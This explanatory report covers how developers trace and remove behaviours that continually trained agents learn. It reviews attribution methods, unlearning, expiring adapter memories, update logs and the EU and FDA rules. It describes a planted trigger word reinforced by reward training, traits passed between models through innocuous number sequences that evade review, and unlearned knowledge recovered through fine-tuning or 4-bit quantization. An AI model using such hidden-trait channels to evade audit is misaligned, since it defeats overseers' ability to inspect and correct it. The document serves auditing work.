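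Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, tested four methods against actual retraining. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on Wikipedia text, and retrained it 400 times on different subsets. For each of 50 test passages, they added up each method's scores for the examples in a subset to predict how well the model trained on that subset would do. The table shows the rank correlation between predictions and results, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation.

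| Method | What it examines | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every step of training | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | A few checkpoints | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | The final model | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | The final model, with compressed gradients | 0.18 |

MAGIC is nearly exact because it calculates backwards through the whole training run. It needs the intermediate states of the run, so an auditor who has only the finished model can't use it. Quirke and colleagues also applied MAGIC to a 7-billion-parameter model that they had fine-tuned on biosecurity texts. They removed the 10% of tokens with the highest scores and retrained. The model's loss on biosecurity questions rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed random tokens instead.

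Even a good ranking may not put the examples an auditor expects at the top. Sindlinger and colleagues trained small GPT-2-type models from scratch, with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical construction or fact. They checked whether three approximate influence methods ranked the removed sentences highly. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked examples contained the construction. For reflexives, such as "The boy hurt himself", at most 30% did, although many of the others were related, such as "the boy hurt his knee".

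Facts were harder to trace. In a model trained on Wikipedia, only 19% of the highest-ranked sentences mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France, while 66% mentioned just one. Removing the supporting sentences and retraining lowered accuracy on 3,221 facts only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The filter may have missed some sentences, and a model can infer a fact from related ones. The test used one random seed, but it shows that removing the obvious source doesn't always stop a model from reproducing a fact.

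### Why repeated lessons are hard to trace

Fine-tuning on invented facts gives a cleaner test, because the model can't have learned them before. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, trained LoRA adapters for Qwen3.5-4B on such facts. In one task, a made-up function always returned the same made-up value. They measured the share of a fact's true source documents that each attribution method placed at the top of its ranking.

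For TRAK, a widely used method, this share fell from about 90% with one document per fact to below 10% with 50. EK-FAC's share fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents worded like the test questions reduced TRAK's share to almost zero. An ordinary word search did well throughout, because the made-up names appeared in both the questions and their sources. An auditor of the ticket agent should therefore search the saved bookings for "Quick buy" before trying a more elaborate method.

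Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to the loss. If p is the model's probability for the correct token, then:

∇(−log p) = (1 − p) · ∇(−log[p / (1 − p)])

The left side is the ordinary gradient, and the right side uses the gradient of the log-odds. At p = 0.99, the factor 1 − p shrinks the ordinary gradient to 1% of the log-odds gradient. The better the model has learned the crucial word, the less that word contributes to the score. Averaging over the whole document reduces its contribution further.

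The researchers therefore used the log-odds gradient and averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one difficult case, with 50 documents per fact and added distractors, the simplest method's success rate rose from 1% to 100%. On another benchmark, removing the highest-ranked documents and retraining reduced accuracy by 40% instead of 8% for TRAK, and by 46% instead of 30% for EK-FAC. These tests asked for single-token answers, whereas an agent's habit may involve a series of actions.

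### Tracing a rewarded attempt

Nautiyal tested attribution in reinforcement learning by teaching Qwen2.5-1.5B to answer prompts containing the made-up word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". Brief supervised training on ten examples introduced the behaviour. GRPO then strengthened it with a bonus for some of the attempts that contained QZXBT.

Retraining could identify the cause of the habit. In an earlier, closely matched version of the experiment, retraining without the attempts that had earned the bonus made the habit 35, 15 and 30 percentage points less common in three runs. Removing the same number of other attempts at random had no effect.

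Gradient methods found the steps where the model was learning something, not the attempts that taught it this habit. About 40% of the attempts they ranked highest had earned the bonus, compared with 9% expected by chance. But ranking attempts by gradient size alone, ignoring QZXBT, worked about as well, giving 42%, 40% and 39% in the three runs. Large gradients coincided with the bonus because the bonus created the differences in reward that GRPO needs to make an update.

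Nautiyal then calculated a separate gradient for each attempt and corrected for how fluent the text was. At picking out the attempts with QZXBT, the method scored 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63 in the three models, where 0.5 is chance. With a fresh set of attempts from the second model, its score fell from 0.62 to 0.53. The gradient for the QZXBT tokens alone was more consistent, which fits what Yu and colleagues found about dilution. The experiment covered one small model and one planted word, but it suggests that an auditor shouldn't rely on a single run of a gradient method to identify the booking that taught an agent something.

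### Why subtracting an old update doesn't undo it

Suppose the auditor has found the responsible update and the developer saved its weight difference. Subtracting this difference from the current weights looks like an exact reversal, but later training makes it wrong. Take a model with one weight that starts at 0 and moves halfway to each new target:

| Target | Weight with all three updates | Weight without the second update |
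|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | not trained |
| 2 | 1.875 | 1.25 |

The second update added 1.25. Subtracting it from the final weight gives 0.625, but a model that had never trained on the second target would have a weight of 1.25. The error comes from the third update. It added only 0.125, because the second update had already brought the weight close to 2. Without the second update, it would have added 0.75.

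The correct adjustment is easy to find in this example because the third update halves any earlier change. Only half of the second update, 0.625, remains, and subtracting that gives 1.25. In a network, each later step alters the effect of an earlier one differently, depending on the weights and data at that step. MAGIC follows these effects through the whole training run, but only for small changes in how much an example counts.

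### Three ways to remove a lesson

| Method | What the developer needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detach an adapter | The lesson in its own adapter, with the base weights frozen | Removes everything in the adapter |
| Restore and replay | An earlier checkpoint and all the later training data | A model trained without the lesson |
| Machine unlearning | The current model and examples of what to remove | An approximation, which may only hide the lesson |

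Detaching an adapter is the cleanest way to remove a behaviour, but it also removes any useful behaviour stored in the same adapter. It works best if no other part of the system was trained while the adapter was active, because parts trained then may have adjusted to it, as the third update adjusted to the second.

In the example, restoring a checkpoint returns the weight to 0.5, and replaying the later updates moves it to 1.25, which is the right answer. The older the lesson, the more updates there are to replay. If a developer updates a model every five hours, as Cursor sometimes does, a lesson from 90 days ago has about 430 updates after it. The later data may also contain the lesson. Once the ticket agent had learned to avoid "Quick buy", its successful bookings all used "Choose seat". Replaying those bookings could teach the habit again, even without the booking that started it.

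Machine unlearning trains an existing model to lose something it learned, which avoids repeating the full training run. In a simple version, the developer reverses the training step for the unwanted examples, so the model becomes less likely to produce them, and trains normally on other examples to protect its other abilities. Ideally, the resulting model would be indistinguishable from one never trained on the unwanted examples. Testing whether it still gives an answer isn't enough to establish this, because the model may stop giving the answer but still contain it.

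In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) took models that had supposedly unlearned a set of facts and fine-tuned them on some of those facts. The models regained 88% of their original accuracy on other facts from the set, which could not be guessed from the ones supplied. The models had learned all these facts in their original training. Deeb and Roger suggest that facts learned in later fine-tuning may be easier to remove, which would help with removing an agent's lessons.

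Even compressing a model can bring back unlearned material. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, and 83% after their weights were rounded to 4 bits. Unlearning often changes weights only slightly, and rounding can erase the change, as it did when Guo and colleagues merged PEAM's adapter into a 4-bit model. Newer methods may resist these attacks, but a developer should try to recover the material before claiming to have removed it.

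*Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory systems, rates parametric memory as the weakest kind for auditing and deletion, and external stores as the strongest for tracking sources and logging deletions.

### Adapter memories that expire

A developer can also plan for removal when storing a memory. *Some Memories Must Fade* (Vijayvargiya and Lokesh, 2026) describes an adapter in which each memory has its own lifespan. The base model, Qwen3-1.7B, and the adapter's A matrix stay frozen. The B matrix has 32 columns, and the system assigns each kind of fact, such as the user's favourite fruit, to two of them. Storing a fact changes only those two columns, and recalling it switches off the other 30.

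The memories are only partly isolated, because each of the 496 possible pairs of columns shares one column with 60 of the others, or about 12%.

A small network called the controller decides whether to store each new fact, how many training steps to use, and how quickly the memory should fade. Each column then shrinks with time:

Bᵢ ← Bᵢ · exp(−Δt / τᵢ)

Δt is the number of days since the last event, and τᵢ is the column's time constant, which ranges from 25 to 20,000 days. With a time constant of 25 days, about 37% of the column's strength remains after 25 days and 5% after 75. A second adapter has learned to read these memories and should answer "Unknown" when a memory is weak or absent.

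The researchers tested the system on 15 simulated users, each with a history of about 600 events generated by a language model. The main test replaced real answers with labels such as "FRUIT_4" so that the system couldn't guess them. The system had to give the right value while a fact was valid and answer "Unknown" after it expired.

| Kind of fact | Right value while valid (%) | "Unknown" after expiry (%) |
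|---|---|---|
| Long-lived, such as a profession | 34 | 78 |
| Repeated routines | 88 | 47 |
| Facts that change, such as a current project | 93 | 21 |
| Brief, such as today's lunch | 83 | 35 |
| Single facts that last for weeks | 71 | 60 |

Average accuracy across the five kinds was 56%. A text store using the same 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 50%, or 55% when the researchers trained the model that managed it. The best conventional training method scored 42%. It recalled current facts well but never answered "Unknown" after one had expired. Given the correct lifespans, the text store reached 64%, so its main difficulty was deciding how long to keep each fact.

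The adapter often lost long-lived facts because they shared columns with other facts. Each new fact sets the time constant of its columns, so a note about lunch can shorten the life of a note about the user's profession. Adding 32 columns reserved for long-lived facts raised recall of those facts from 34% to 75%. But once those facts had expired, the system answered "Unknown" for only 27% of them, down from 78%.

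Expiry in this design is weaker than deletion. Shrinking a column to 5% of its strength doesn't change its direction, so anyone with the adapter file could multiply the column by 20 and might recover the fact, unless a later fact had altered the same column. In the tests, a fact counted as expired when the model answered "Unknown", which doesn't show that the fact was gone from the weights. To erase a fact, the developer would have to set its columns to zero, which would also damage other facts that use them.

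### What an update log should contain

Both retraining and replay depend on records that the developer made during training. A useful log would have an entry for every update to the agent's weights:

| Item | Purpose |
|---|---|
| The training data, with complete attempts, rewards and dates | Search for a suspected cause, or retrain without it |
| The source of each example, including the model version that produced it | Find shared sources and lessons repeated in the agent's own output |
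| The model version before and after the update | Compare the two versions, or restore the earlier one |
| The training settings, data order, random seed and software version | Repeat the update |
| The weight difference | Check that the recorded update produced the released model |
| Test results before and after the update, including failures | Find when a behaviour first appeared |

The training logs in Nautiyal's experiment contained only hashes, short codes calculated from the text of each attempt, and not the text itself. A hash can confirm that a given text matches the original but can't be used to reproduce it, so Nautiyal had to analyse newly generated attempts. The settings matter too, because one training run had silently resumed from an earlier, interrupted run and mixed the checkpoints of the two. The run still passed a simple check that training had taken place, and the problem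 was found only by counting the attempts and checking for old checkpoints.

A dataset's name doesn't establish where its contents came from. *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them* (2026) traced more than 99.7% of 1.45 million problems from reinforcement learning datasets to 20 original sources. A developer who removed one dataset might therefore leave copies of the same problems in several others.

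Keeping every weight difference can take a lot of space. For a model with 27 billion 16-bit weights, one complete difference takes 54 gigabytes, so a new version every five hours would produce about 95 terabytes a year. Adapters are much smaller. Reinforcement learning leaves many weights unchanged, so the differences it produces should compress well.

The log may hold information that a user wants deleted. Ding and colleagues argue that deleting a record should extend to everything derived from it, and that a developer should be able to trace and reverse the record's effects. If a user of the ticket agent asks for a booking to be deleted, the developer can erase its text but keep an identifier and a list of the updates that used it. The list shows which model versions need checking, and the developer can still replay the updates without that booking. Ding and colleagues surveyed 435 works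 and found more attention to storing and retrieving information than to governing or removing it.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Even with a complete log, it may be impossible to tell what a model learned. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a language model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything else, then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy chose owls more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before the fine-tuning. The cat-preferring model in Minder and colleagues' audit came from the same kind of training.

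A log of this training would contain every number sequence but no reference to owls. Cloud and colleagues also had language models examine the data, but this did not reliably detect such traits. The effect largely disappeared when the model that generated the numbers and the model trained on them had different base models. This suggests that the trait lies in patterns that affect only closely related models, not in a message that a reader could decode.

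The ticket agent's associative memory shows how this can happen. Suppose a teacher and a student both start with weights (0, 0). The teacher learns to avoid "Quick buy" on site A, whose key is (1, 0), and its weights become (−1, 0). On a different page, with key (0.6, 0.8), the teacher's score is −0.6. The student learns to reproduce this score, and its weights become −0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.36, −0.48). The student now scores "Quick buy" on site A at −0.36, although its training never included site A.

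Copying the teacher on one page moved the student's weights partly towards the teacher's, which affected other pages too. Cloud and colleagues proved more generally that, if the two networks start with the same weights, a small enough training step on the teacher's output, whatever the subject, can't move the student away from the teacher.

This matters for agents because they often train on text from earlier versions of themselves. If the May version of the ticket agent has an unwanted habit, its accounts of unrelated hotel bookings could pass that habit to the June version. A search of those accounts for "Quick buy" would find nothing. If a log recorded which model version wrote each training example, an auditor could at least trace the accounts to the May version and test its behaviour.

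### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help monitor the system in use. Article 15 requires developers of systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to address any such feedback loops.

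These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Neither article requires a developer to link a learned behaviour to the experience that caused it. A log of an agent's actions could satisfy much of Article 12 without containing the training data or weight difference behind an update.

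In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices submit a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes to the device's AI, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. It covers the data, retraining, performance tests and release of each update, so it includes several items in the update log. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. The plan is optional, and a change outside it may need a new application. It relies on testing each new version and doesn't require the manufacturer to show which training example caused a change in behaviour.
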